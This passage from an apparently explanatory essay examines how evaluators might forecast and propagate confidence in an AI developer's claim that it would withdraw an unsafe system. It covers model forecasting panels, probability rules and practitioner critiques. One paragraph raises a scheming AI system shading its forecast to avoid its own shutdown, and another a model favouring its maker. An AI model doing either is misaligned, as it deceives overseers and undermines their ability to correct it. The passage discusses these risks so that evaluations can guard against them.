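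To test the panel against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. Most of this accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz removed the agents' names, so the estimates relied on information about each agent beyond the scores provided. The panels' stated ranges were much worse than their best guesses, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

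For an evaluator, the most useful result is that simulated panels can reveal ambiguous wording in a question. In a rerun of the ransomware study, the briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid when a victim does pay, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the average over all victims, $165,000. The researchers found this misreading by examining the panels' reasoning. When they restated the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Running a draft of the withdrawal question past several models would be a cheap way to find such problems before human experts see it, even if the evaluator ignores the models' probabilities.

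### A developer's private decision

The withdrawal claim is harder for a model than the questions in these tests for at least two reasons. It is conditional on a signed finding that the system is unsafe, and much of the relevant evidence is private.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement. A model that overlooks the condition would make the same mistake as a human expert who pictures the company on a normal day.

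Forecasting from private evidence has been tested even less. *AI forecasting in 2026* found no study of how well bots answer questions about an organisation using its internal documents, and suggests that they could do notably worse, because most models learn from public data first. *AIA Forecaster* questions whether current benchmarks are relevant even to many public fields, since the benchmarks include questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Without the customer contracts or the suspension clause, a model can at best estimate how AI companies in general behave.

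An evaluator could run the missing study on a small scale, using the many past deadlines in the developer's records, such as dates for security patches. For each deadline, the evaluator would give the model only the documents that existed beforehand, ask for the probability that the developer met it, and compare the answers with what happened. Leakage is less of a worry because the outcomes were never public, although the training data might include them if the model was trained on the company's files. Accurate forecasts would show that the model can use internal documents, but not that it can predict a costly withdrawal.

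The evaluator should also change the evidence and check that the forecast responds sensibly. Removing the suspension clause should raise the probability of withdrawal, while adding a successful drill should raise it only slightly. A model that gives the same answer with and without the clause has probably not used it. Lorenz and Fritz treat this sensitivity as a necessary condition for trusting an estimate, and it is much easier to test with models than with people, who remember their previous answers.

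### Adding models to a human panel

Barrett and colleagues call their results preliminary. Until more work shows whether models predict well on questions relevant to safety cases, they expect Delphi panels to consist of humans, with or without help from models. In the mixed panel they describe, the model presents its predictions and reasons, and the human experts refine them with current information and their knowledge of the field. They hope this would speed up agreement, reduce blind spots and improve calibration.

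Some evidence supports combining models with human experts. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecast accuracy by 24% to 28%. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) compared Google's Gemini with a panel of senior sleep experts on a questionnaire about insomnia. Gemini's answers were logical and evidence-based but lacked the experts' practical experience. For the withdrawal claim, a model could search the dossier for clauses that everyone missed, and the governance specialist could judge how a board would use them.

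If the experts see the model's 0.70 before they answer, however, they may anchor on it, and their agreement with the model would then mean little. They should first answer privately, then read the model's reasons, and then discuss the claim. The evaluator can withhold the model's number until they have given their final estimates. Faster agreement has little benefit for this claim, since the experts' disagreement is itself useful to a decision-maker.

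### Letting a developer's model judge the developer

A developer could easily run such a panel on its own model, but that model should not be the only judge. The developer trained the model, which shapes how it describes the company, and if it learned from the company's published promises, it might repeat them as forecasts. The developer would also control the prompt, the roles and the number of runs, so it could keep adjusting them until the answer suited the safety case.

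An evaluator can test for favouritism by writing one fictional dossier and presenting it under different company names. The numbers here are invented:

| | Dossier named company A | Dossier named company B |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Company B's model | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Company A's model rates A 0.15 higher than B, while company B's model rates A 0.05 lower than B. If A has a better reputation, both models should reflect that. These numbers fit a real difference of 0.05 in A's favour, plus a bonus of 0.10 that each model gives its own maker. An evaluator who found such a bonus should drop both models from the panel for these two companies.

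The problem is worse if the panel runs on the system that the safety case covers, because that system would be forecasting its own shutdown. The safety case has to address the possibility that the system schemes, and a scheming system might have a reason to give whatever answer keeps it running. Readers would already have to trust the system to accept its forecast as evidence that it is safe to use.

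It is better for the evaluator to choose the models, take them from several companies, and fix the prompt and number of runs in advance. At least one model should be open-weight. In benchmark tests by Lorenz and Fritz, the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own computers, which keeps the developer's contracts confidential. It can also store an exact copy so another reviewer can repeat the forecast years later.

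## What one forecast does to confidence in the whole case

Once an evaluator has a probability for the withdrawal claim, from people or from language models, they still have to work out how it affects the claims above it. Propagation means calculating confidence in a higher claim from the probabilities of the claims below it. Barrett and colleagues try it on the seven-day claim about detecting a novel attack and taking the system offline. They use 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three sub-claims, and they also assume a probability for the side-claim attached to each sub-claim's evidence.

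| Sub-claim | Probability given the evidence | Side-claim | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Withdrawal within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

They also assign 0.8 to the side-claim joining the three, which is that the activities follow one another without delay. This brings the total to seven parts, and the seven-day claim follows if all of them are true.

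### The product and the sum of doubts

Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules for this calculation. The product rule starts from the fact that the probability of A and B both being true is P(A) × P(B|A). If A and B are independent, P(B|A) is the same as P(B), so the evaluator can simply multiply all the parts:

$$0.48 \times 0.81 \times 0.56 \times 0.8 \approx 0.17$$

The other rule adds up doubts, where the doubt in a part is 1 minus its probability. The seven parts can only fail to be jointly true if at least one is false, and the probability of that is never more than the sum of the separate doubts. For parts with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

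$$P(\text{all true}) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Here the doubts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. The formula gives −0.5, but a probability can't be below 0, so the bound is 0. The seven-day claim could still be true, but a bound of 0 doesn't guarantee it any support.

The 0.17 is the probability that every part of the argument holds, but the developer could still act within a week if one part failed. Distrust of the executives may also lower the figure twice, through the 0.8 for withdrawal and the 0.7 for its side-claim. If the 0.7 reflects only doubt already included in the 0.8, removing it raises the product to 0.25.

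### Why 95% needs 99.3% in every part

Barrett and colleagues then ask how good the parts would have to be for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven have the same probability *p*, the two rules give

$$p^7 = 0.95 \Rightarrow p \approx 0.9927, \qquad 1 - 7(1-p) = 0.95 \Rightarrow p \approx 0.9929.$$

So each part needs about 99.3% confidence. The rules give nearly the same result because, for a small doubt *d*, (1 − *d*)⁷ is 1 − 7*d* plus much smaller terms. When *d* is 0.007, the largest of those terms is about 0.001.

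If the probability of timely withdrawal stays at 0.8, confidence in the whole fragment cannot exceed 0.8, even if the other parts are certain. The industry is also unlikely to record the 427 timely withdrawals needed to support a probability of 0.993. The fragment is only a small part of a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby work through an argument four levels deep in which every step has four premises. If each of the 256 parts at the bottom has a probability of 0.99, their product is below 0.08.

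Both rules also penalise developers for being open about what their case depends on. A developer that deletes the joining side-claim from the diagram raises the product from 0.17 to 0.22, even though the risk of a delay between the activities is unchanged. Barrett and colleagues also note that a more thorough safety case tends to get a lower score.

### When the parts depend on each other

Only the product rule assumes that the parts are independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that both rules do. The sum of doubts holds however the parts depend on each other. If detection is late in 40 of 100 equally likely scenarios and withdrawal is late in 20, at most 60 scenarios contain a failure. The number is exactly 60 if the two are never late in the same scenario, and lower if they sometimes are, because adding 40 and 20 counts the shared scenarios twice.

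They also say, incorrectly, that the sum is exact when the failures are independent. It is exact when no two failures happen together. Two independent parts with doubts of 0.1 each have a 0.19 chance of at least one failure, slightly less than the sum of 0.20.

The sum of doubts is the lower of two limits named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The upper limit is the probability of the weakest part, since all seven cannot be true more often than any one of them:

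$$\max\left(0,\; \sum p_i - (n-1)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min(p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

For the fragment, the range is 0 to 0.6. Confidence is 0.6 if every other failure falls within the 40 scenarios where the detection claim is false, and 0 if every scenario contains at least one failure. With all seven parts at 0.993, the range would be only 0.95 to 0.993, so dependence matters most when the argument is weak.

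A shared cause of failure usually puts the right answer above the product, and so outside the range between the two rules (here 0 to 0.17) where Bloomfield and Rushby expected reasonable estimates to lie. In their own example of dependence, two protections in a computer, one separating tasks in time and one in memory, may both rely on the same core of the operating system. Suppose this core works with probability 0.9 and the protections fail only when it fails. Then both hold with probability 0.9, while the product gives 0.81.

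Slow detection and slow withdrawal could easily share causes. Barrett and colleagues mention a common budget, team and body of research. A management that underfunds monitoring may also be reluctant to shut down a profitable system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of developers take safety seriously, and that they detect an attack in time with probability 0.8 and withdraw in time with probability 0.95. For the other half, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.65. The averages are 0.6 and 0.8, but the probability of both is 0.51, not the 0.48 it would be if the two were independent. Among developers that detect the attack in time, 85% also withdraw in time.

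Fast detection can also make withdrawal less likely. An alert raised within a day may rest on thin evidence, so executives could reasonably hesitate to act on it, whereas a slower investigation might leave them little to dispute. An evaluator who doesn't know which effect is stronger should ask the experts how they would change their forecast for withdrawal if detection had been fast and if it had been slow.

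### Seven days in total

Meeting all three deadlines without gaps is enough to finish within seven days, but it isn't necessary, because time saved in one activity can make up for time lost in another. Suppose the three activities are independent and take the following times:

| Activity | Possible times in days | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1, 3 or 10 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Revision | 3, 5 or 8 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
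| Withdrawal | 1 or 4 | 0.8, 0.2 |

The developer meets all three deadlines with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.43. It can also miss the detection deadline and still finish in exactly seven days, if detection takes three days, revision three and withdrawal one. That adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.12. No other combination with a missed deadline is fast enough, so the probability of finishing within seven days is about 0.55.

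In this example, dependence also affects the probability of finishing within a week less than the probability of meeting every deadline. If every four-day withdrawal follows a late detection, and is equally common after three-day and ten-day detections, the probability of meeting every deadline rises to 0.54 and that of finishing within a week to about 0.62. If every four-day withdrawal instead follows a one-day detection, the figures fall to 0.36 and 0.51. The probability of meeting every deadline therefore differs by 0.18 between the two cases, and that of finishing within a week by about 0.11.

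The evaluator should therefore ask how long detection and revision will take, as well as withdrawal. When asking about revision and withdrawal, the evaluator should state how long the earlier activities took, so that the experts can account for any dependence on those times. If each time is measured from the end of the previous activity, it also includes any waiting, and the joining side-claim with its 0.8 is no longer needed. As a check, the experts can directly estimate the total time from the start of the attack until the system goes offline.

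Separate deadlines are useful for running the company, since a manager can be responsible for one and an auditor can see who missed it. But they are a poor basis for calculating confidence in a limit on the total.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use. They object that both rules largely ignore why an argument has several sub-claims. In the new method, a concern is a scenario in which the higher claim is false, and confidence grows as sub-claims eliminate concerns. The formula depends on how the sub-claims do this:

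- In a *diversity* argument, different kinds of evidence support the same claim, so the evaluator multiplies the doubts. If testing leaves a 5% doubt that software contains unreachable code and an independent analysis leaves 10%, the doubt that remains is 0.5%.
- In a *partitioned* argument, each sub-claim covers a separate share of the concerns, and the evaluator takes an average weighted by those shares.
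- In a *containment* argument, one sub-claim eliminates every concern that the others do, so the evaluator uses the highest confidence among them.
- In a *cumulative* argument, each sub-claim builds on the ones before it and all are necessary. The evaluator multiplies, but uses the probability of each sub-claim given that the earlier ones are true.

In each case, the evaluator then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. For the software example, 90% confidence that the two kinds of evidence are different enough lowers the result from 99.5% to about 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone.

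Bloomfield and Rushby apply the method to Barrett and colleagues' fragment and classify it as cumulative. They multiply 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 to get about 0.22, which the joining side-claim reduces to the same 0.17 as before. The formula is right, but the evaluator has to elicit each probability conditional on the earlier sub-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby go too far in calling the product exact here on the grounds that the wording of the sub-claims already makes each conditional on its predecessors. "Within five days of detection" fixes when the five days begin, but doesn't imply that detection was on time. Nor did Barrett and colleagues choose 0.8 for withdrawal on the assumption that the earlier activities had gone well. In the example with two kinds of developer, that assumption would have changed the figure to 0.85.

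Choosing the wrong formula would be a much bigger mistake. If a developer called the fragment a diversity argument, its confidence before the joining side-claim would be 1 − 0.52 × 0.19 × 0.44, or about 0.96. This is absurd because fast detection is no substitute for switching the system off. A second, independent way of detecting attacks would add real diversity. If outside researchers had a 0.5 probability of noticing an attack within a day, the probability of detection would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such gains depend on how much the sources overlap. For two sub-claims at 49%, the formula gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

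The choice matters even more at the top of the case, where the template splits cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. Suppose an evaluator has 0.95 confidence in the claim about conventional attacks and only 0.17 in the claim about novel ones, and thinks that 90% of the risk is conventional. The partitioned formula gives about 0.87. But if the top-level claim requires the system to be acceptably safe against both kinds of attack, its probability can't exceed 0.17. The 0.87 is roughly the probability that the developer is prepared for the next attack, whichever kind it is. A weighted average could almost completely hide a weak withdrawal forecast, so the evaluator should find out which probability the decision-maker needs before using one.

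For more complicated dependence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain facts affect which others. The example with two kinds of developer is a very small network, with arrows from management's attitude to detection and to withdrawal. Software cannot derive the network from the safety case because the argument doesn't record these influences, so a person has to identify them.

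Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, instead use subjective logic, which replaces a single probability with three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. Two timely withdrawals in five cases give 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Splitting the uncertainty evenly between belief and disbelief gives a probability of 3/7, or 0.43, as in the earlier Beta calculation. With 200 timely withdrawals in 500 cases, the probability would be similar, at 0.40, but the uncertainty would fall to 0.004. A decision-maker could then see whether a middling probability comes from mixed evidence or from very little evidence.

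Herd and colleagues also consider how likely a claim is to hold if its assumption is false, whereas simply multiplying the probabilities assumes that the claim then fails. Suppose the developer withdraws in time with probability 0.8 if the drill was representative and 0.4 if it was not. If there is a 0.7 chance that the drill was representative, the probability of timely withdrawal is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.68, instead of 0.56. The method has separate rules for combining independent and dependent sources of evidence about one claim, so two drills run by the same staff need not count as independent. But its rule for requiring several claims at once still assumes independence, so it does not by itself solve the problem of detection and withdrawal.

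### Whether the withdrawal forecast deserves more work

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, mostly advise against putting numbers on evidence, but they recommend "what if" experiments with a range of values. This is sensitivity analysis, and it can be useful even to someone who doubts that confidence in a safety case can be measured at all. The simplest version makes part of the fragment certain and recalculates the product:

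| What becomes certain | Confidence in the seven-day claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17 |
| Revision given its evidence | 0.19 |
| Withdrawal given its evidence | 0.22 |
| The side-claim for withdrawal | 0.25 |
| Detection given its evidence | 0.29 |
| Withdrawal and its side-claim | 0.31 |
| Everything except withdrawal and its side-claim | 0.56 |

Suppose a decision-maker requires a probability of at least 0.70. The three experts on the human panel gave withdrawal probabilities of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. They had already considered how much a drill proves, so the calculation omits the side-claim about the drill. If the other five parts have the probabilities Barrett and colleagues assumed, the seven-day claim comes to 0.16, 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the expert. All three fall short, so another meeting of the panel would be a waste of time. If the developer raised the other five parts to 0.99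 each, the same forecasts would give 0.48, 0.76 and 0.90. The decision would then depend on which expert was right, and most of the remaining effort should go into the withdrawal forecast.

Where effort helps most also depends on whether the evaluator uses separate deadlines or total time. In the example with activities of different lengths, suppose the developer can move 0.1 of probability either from three-day to one-day detection or from four-day to one-day withdrawal.

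| Improvement | All deadlines met | Finished within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Faster detection | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Faster withdrawal | 0.49 | 0.62 |

If every deadline has to be met, improving detection looks like the higher priority. If only the total time matters, improving withdrawal does, because a quick revision can make up for detection that takes three days, but nothing in the example makes up for withdrawal that takes four.

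Barrett and colleagues use the product to decide which of two defeaters to investigate first: evidence that past novel attacks went undetected for weeks, or evidence that executives would not follow the shutdown protocol under pressure. They assume that refuting the first would raise detection from 0.6 to 0.85 and refuting the second would raise withdrawal from 0.8 to 0.9. Confidence in the seven-day claim would then rise by about 0.07 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. (They report 0.08 and 0.03 because they subtract rounded figures.) But their diagram attaches the second defeater to the side-claim about the drill. Raising that claim from 0.7 to 0.9 would add 0.05, so much of the difference between the two gains comes from which claim they applied the second defeater to.

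Barrett and colleagues' priority score adds this gain to the probability that the defeater is valid, then divides by the effort of investigating it. The detection defeater scores 1.38 and the withdrawal defeater 0.85. With no gain, the scores would still be 1.25 and 0.81, so a doubt that hardly affects the conclusion can rank first. Barrett and colleagues let users weight the terms and advise testing the weights. Multiplying the probability by the gain, instead of adding them, would be a simpler fix.

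An evaluator can compare an improvement with its cost by converting confidence into expected harm. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report gives a formula that averages the risk if the argument is correct and the risk if it is not, weighting each by the probability of that case. Suppose a novel attack causes an average loss of $0.2 billion if the system is offline within seven days and $2 billion if it is not. Faster withdrawal raises the probability of meeting that deadline from 0.552 to 0.621, which reduces the expected loss by about $124 million per attack. If the loss after a missed deadline is only $0.5 billion, the reduction is about $21 million. An evaluator who cannot tell which loss is more realistic would probably learn more from studying past attacks than from refining the 0.8.

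## Whether to state a single number at all

Every calculation so far has needed someone to write down a number for the withdrawal claim, such as 0.8. Many safety engineers think nobody should. Their argument has roughly three premises:

- A number should influence a deployment decision only if there is good evidence that the method behind it gives trustworthy results.
- There is no such evidence for numerical confidence in safety cases.
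- Decision-makers will trust a number more than a verbal judgment, even if the support for both is equally thin.

If all three are true, stating a probability could easily do more harm than good, so the developer should describe its evidence and doubts in words.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

The best support for the premise about missing evidence is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), in which the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. Most of the proposals offered only a worked example with a plausible answer as evidence.

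One team tested its method on 31 master's students. The method's results typically differed from the students' judgments by about one step on a five-point scale, about as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. But the team had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate, though it is not known whether they could judge this.

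Graydon and Holloway then looked for inputs that would make each method give an absurd answer. They found some for nine of the twelve methods, and had no suitable worked example to adapt for the other three. In one counterexample, the argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated two hazards. The analyst is 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Raising the 85% to 99.9% raises the result to 90.0%. Lowering it to 0.1% only lowers the result to 86.4%, so by this method an analyst with almost no confidence in the list would still have good reason to trust the system.

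The product rule would pass this test, because multiplying by 0.001 gives a result close to zero. It is more vulnerable to another counterexample, which involves a system with 21 hazards. The evidence on one hazard was nearly worthless, but the method Graydon and Holloway were examining still rated the argument acceptable because the evidence on the others was good. When they recorded 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the method rejected the argument, although the system and the evidence were the same. The product rule's result also depends on how the hazards are divided, since it penalises more detailed safety cases.

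These objections apply more to the confidence calculated for a whole safety case than to a forecast for one claim. An evaluator can partly check the panel that made the withdrawal forecast by scoring its other forecasts. Nobody has a comparable record of how many systems with safety cases rated at 90% turned out to be safe. Graydon and Holloway suggest compiling one, but accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

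They also propose an easier test. If different analysts apply a method to the same argument and get very different results, the method isn't measuring confidence. Expert panels can fail this test too, as the two groups in SaferAI's malware workshop did.

### Why practitioners dislike the numbers

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, one had a positive opinion, and five had no opinion or gave unclear answers.

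Some critics doubted that the methods work. Some went further and said that a number with no basis is worse than none, because people who rightly trust numbers elsewhere in engineering will trust this one too. Without a number, they would have to find another way to judge the case. Others thought that a safety case contains too much detail to reduce to a few figures, or that experts cannot reliably turn what they know into probabilities. One critic imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident its system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove that figure.

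Ten of the 19 said that the results were hard to interpret. For example, it may be unclear whether 0.82 is high enough to deploy the system and, if not, whether 0.87 would be. Thirteen mentioned the extra work. One recent method needs four numbers for each leaf claim and three for each higher claim, so a safety case with 300 leaf claims and 200 higher claims would need 1,800 numbers.

The interviews are better evidence of what participants think of numerical methods than of how well the methods work. Only two participants had used a numerical method on a real system, and neither was among the 13 critics. The researchers also recruited participants from their own professional networks. The one enthusiast liked numerical methods because experts find it easier to correct a starting figure than to produce one, but a starting figure can also anchor their estimates.

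Of the 19 participants, 17 said that assessing confidence had helped their past projects. All 19 had used some form of review, and 12 had searched for defeaters. One said that their organisation's first such search found about 25 problems that earlier safety cases had missed. But Diemert and colleagues report that nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters, and that two reviewers can reach different conclusions whether or not they use numbers.

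Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold for their cyber template because they thought numbers would suggest rigour that does not exist. Their wording avoids false precision, but a clairvoyant could not interpret "unacceptable". Similarly, two reviewers can agree that a timely withdrawal is "likely" when one means 0.6 and the other means 0.95.

### Smaller jobs for the numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby partly answer the critics. They measure confidence mainly by whether the argument is logically sound, according to *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025). An argument is sound if its premises are true, or at least reasonable, and the conclusion follows from them. Probabilities come afterwards, mainly to show which uncertainties matter most. This order deals with the example of the 21 hazards,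 because the nearly worthless evidence would make the argument unsound before anyone calculated a probability.

It helps less with the withdrawal claim. The main defeater is that executives would lose money by switching the system off, which is true, and no evidence will completely remove the doubt this raises. If reviewers insist on refuting the defeater, the safety case can never be sound. If they accept it as a remaining doubt, they have judged that the executives will probably act anyway, and someone can reasonably ask how probable they think that is.

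Numbers are also safer for comparing options than for approving a system. Suppose an evaluator gives timely withdrawal a probability of 0.70 under the present managers and 0.85 with an independent shutdown authority. If both figures are 0.10 too high, the independent authority is still the better option, but a decision-maker who requires at least 0.70 would have wrongly accepted the present managers. Even comparisons can mislead if the two arguments divide their claims differently, as with the merged hazards.

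A more basic reply is that leaving a number out of the safety case does not remove it from the decision. Suppose that a year of deployment is worth $50 million and that there is a 2% chance of a finding during the year. If a finding arrives, a late withdrawal costs $5 billion and a timely one costs nothing. With *p* as the probability of timely withdrawal, and amounts in millions of dollars, deployment is worthwhile only if

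$$0.02 \times (1-p) \times 5000 < 50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.5.$$

Someone who accepts these figures and approves the system is acting as if *p* were above 0.5, whether or not anyone has written down a value for *p*. If a late withdrawal would cost $10 billion, *p* would have to be above 0.75 to justify approval.

This reply is right but fairly weak, because the decision implies only a limit on *p*, and only for someone who has settled the other figures. It isn't evidence that the panel's average of 0.75 is accurate. Graydon and Holloway consider a similar reply, that people have to assess confidence somehow, and answer that this doesn't justify using an unproven method. Still, the calculation gives the panel an easier question, which is whether *p* is above 0.5. The experts who answered 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 disagree widely about *p*, but two of them put it above 0.5 and the third is undecided.

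### Ranges and subjective logic

Evaluators also have options between a single number, such as 0.75, and a word, such as "likely". The simplest is to report the panel's range, 0.50 to 0.95. A single person can give a range too, and bets are one way to define it. The lower end is the most she would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the developer withdraws in time, and the upper end is the least she would accept for selling one. At prices in between, she would neither buy nor sell.

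A range shows disagreement or hesitation that an average hides, but it can quickly become too wide to use. If seven independent claims each have a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the probability that all seven are true could be from 0.08 to 0.48. The decision-maker also needs a rule for cases where the required probability falls inside the range. Using the lower end is cautious, but it means the most pessimistic expert alone determines the decision.

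Subjective logic, which Herd and colleagues apply to safety cases, gave a belief of 2/7, a disbelief of 3/7 and an uncertainty of 2/7 for the five past withdrawals. To turn these into a probability, the evaluator needs a base rate, which is the probability to use when there is no evidence at all. With belief *b*, uncertainty *u* and base rate *a*,

$$P = b + a\,u.$$

The 0.43 calculated earlier assumes a base rate of 0.5. A base rate of 0.2 gives 0.34, and one of 0.8 gives 0.51. The choice of base rate would hardly matter with hundreds of cases. If there were no cases, the probability would equal the base rate, and the reader could tell this from the uncertainty of 1.

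The warning also carries through to the top-level claim. When Herd and colleagues entered completely uncertain evidence into a small example, that claim came out completely uncertain. When they entered complete belief in the evidence, belief in the claim was only 0.86, because they had left a little uncertainty in every step of the argument. However, they chose the values for those steps themselves, and the method doesn't make such values easier to obtain. It requires experts to give more numbers than ordinary probability does.

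### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a related approach and explains it with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Only the two blank sides are ruled out, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

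Lohn suggests asking experts not only for a probability but also how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Suppose the governance specialist answers 0.3 to both for the withdrawal claim, citing the suspension clause as evidence against. The remaining 0.4 is ignorance. Her Belief is the evidence for, 0.3, and her Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against, or 0.7. Lohn calculates the probability as the evidence for divided by all the evidence, which is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

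If she had answered 0.05 to both questions, the probability would still be 0.50, but the Plausibility would be 0.95. A decision-maker should treat these two cases differently. In the first, the specialist has substantial reasons on both sides. In the second, she knows almost nothing, so further research might change her mind completely.

Combining experts' answers is harder. The engineer's 0.95 could come from 0.57 for the claim, 0.03 against it and 0.40 assigned to ignorance. Lohn describes two rules for combining such answers. Dempster's rule spreads any conflict between the experts proportionally over the other results, and gives a Belief of 0.63 and a Plausibility of 0.83. Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance, and gives a Belief of 0.52 and a Plausibility of 0.86.

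Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is false for two people who have read the same dossier. Because of this assumption, Dempster's rule can produce a higher Belief than either expert has. For experts who judge the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average.

The answers can also convert to very different probabilities depending on the formula. Evidence of 0.10 for and 0.02 against, with 0.88 ignorance, gives a probability of 0.83 by Lohn's formula but 0.54 by subjective logic with a base rate of 0.5. Lohn concedes that the rules can give strange results and that experts may be no better at estimating these quantities than at estimating probabilities. His main aim is to make risk easier to discuss, and the two extra questions are useful for that even if nobody calculates anything from the answers.

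### Rating the knowledge behind the number

The risk researcher Terje Aven proposed assessing the strength of the knowledge behind a probability. Hafver and colleagues adapt his criteria to safety cases. They consider knowledge strong if the evidence points clearly in one direction after a search for counter-evidence, its meaning is not in dispute, its source has no conflict of interest, and experts recognise the method behind it. If the source has a conflict of interest, an independent party can verify the evidence instead.

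The withdrawal claim does badly on most of these. Some past cases support it and others count against it, and a successful drill may show only that the developer can withdraw. The drill records and incident log also come from the developer, although an outside audit could fix that. An evaluator might therefore report "0.75, weak knowledge". This is easy to understand, but no formula determines whether 0.75 with weak knowledge is better than 0.65 with strong knowledge, and the rating is lost if someone puts only the 0.75 into a larger calculation.

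Hafver and colleagues would leave out the number. They call a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise call it uncertain. If reviewers are uncertain whether the drill was representative, the withdrawal claim is uncertain however well the drill went. The top-level claim then becomes uncertain too, and Hafver and colleagues think nobody should accept an argument whose top-level claim is uncertain.

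As the one exception, they let a developer treat a claim as an assumption if someone can reliably enforce it, or can detect when it fails and respond. An ordinary emergency protocol wouldn't qualify, because the people who would enforce it are the ones whose decision is in doubt. An automatic cut-off that managers cannot disable might qualify. This exception shifts the focus from the exact forecast to the developer's arrangements, which the developer can change.

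A drawback of Hafver and colleagues' method is that it treats probabilities of 0.50 and 0.95 alike if the knowledge behind them is weak. It would probably also reject every safety case that depends on an executive's future decision, though some people will consider that a strength. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

### Arguing for the probability inside the case

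The developer can instead make the probability part of the claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The claim might become "if a finding arrives, there is at least a 70% chance that the developer will withdraw the system within a day". The developer must then support the 70% with evidence and side-claims, each of which critics can dispute. If the developer relies on an automatic cut-off, for example, critics can question how likely managers are not to interfere with it.

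This also changes what the rest of the safety case has to show. The claim that the developer *will* withdraw in time needs a probability close to 1. If the claim is instead that the yearly chance of a late withdrawal is below 1%, and a finding has a 2% chance of arriving in a given year, then a 70% chance of timely withdrawal is enough, because 0.02 × 0.30 is 0.6%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that building a probabilistic target into the argument might make high confidence easier to reach, though they leave this as an open question.

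The new claim needs careful wording, because even a clairvoyant could not say whether a single decision had a 70% chance of being made in time. The developer could define the chance as a frequency, claiming that at least 70% of developers with the same arrangements would act in time. Reviewers would still have to judge whether that is true, and the 70% does not include their doubt about it.

The table shows how a decision-maker who requires a probability of at least 0.70 might read each kind of report.

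| Form of report | Withdrawal claim | Is it at least 0.70? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three experts | 0.75 | Yes |
| Range of three experts | 0.50–0.95 | Undecided |
| Subjective logic, from five past cases | Belief 2/7, disbelief 3/7, uncertainty 2/7 | No, since even a base rate of 1 gives only 0.57 |
| Belief and Plausibility, from two experts by Yager's rule | 0.52 and 0.86 | Undecided |
| Number with a knowledge rating | 0.75, weak knowledge | Yes, if weak knowledge is acceptable |
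| Probability inside the claim | "At least a 70% chance" | Yes, if the argument for it is sound |

Some of the differences come from the evidence rather than the format, because the subjective logic row is based only on past cases and not on the experts' answers. For this claim, the evaluator could avoid most of the new mathematics by reporting all three experts' answers, their reasons and a knowledge rating.

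### Google DeepMind's published case

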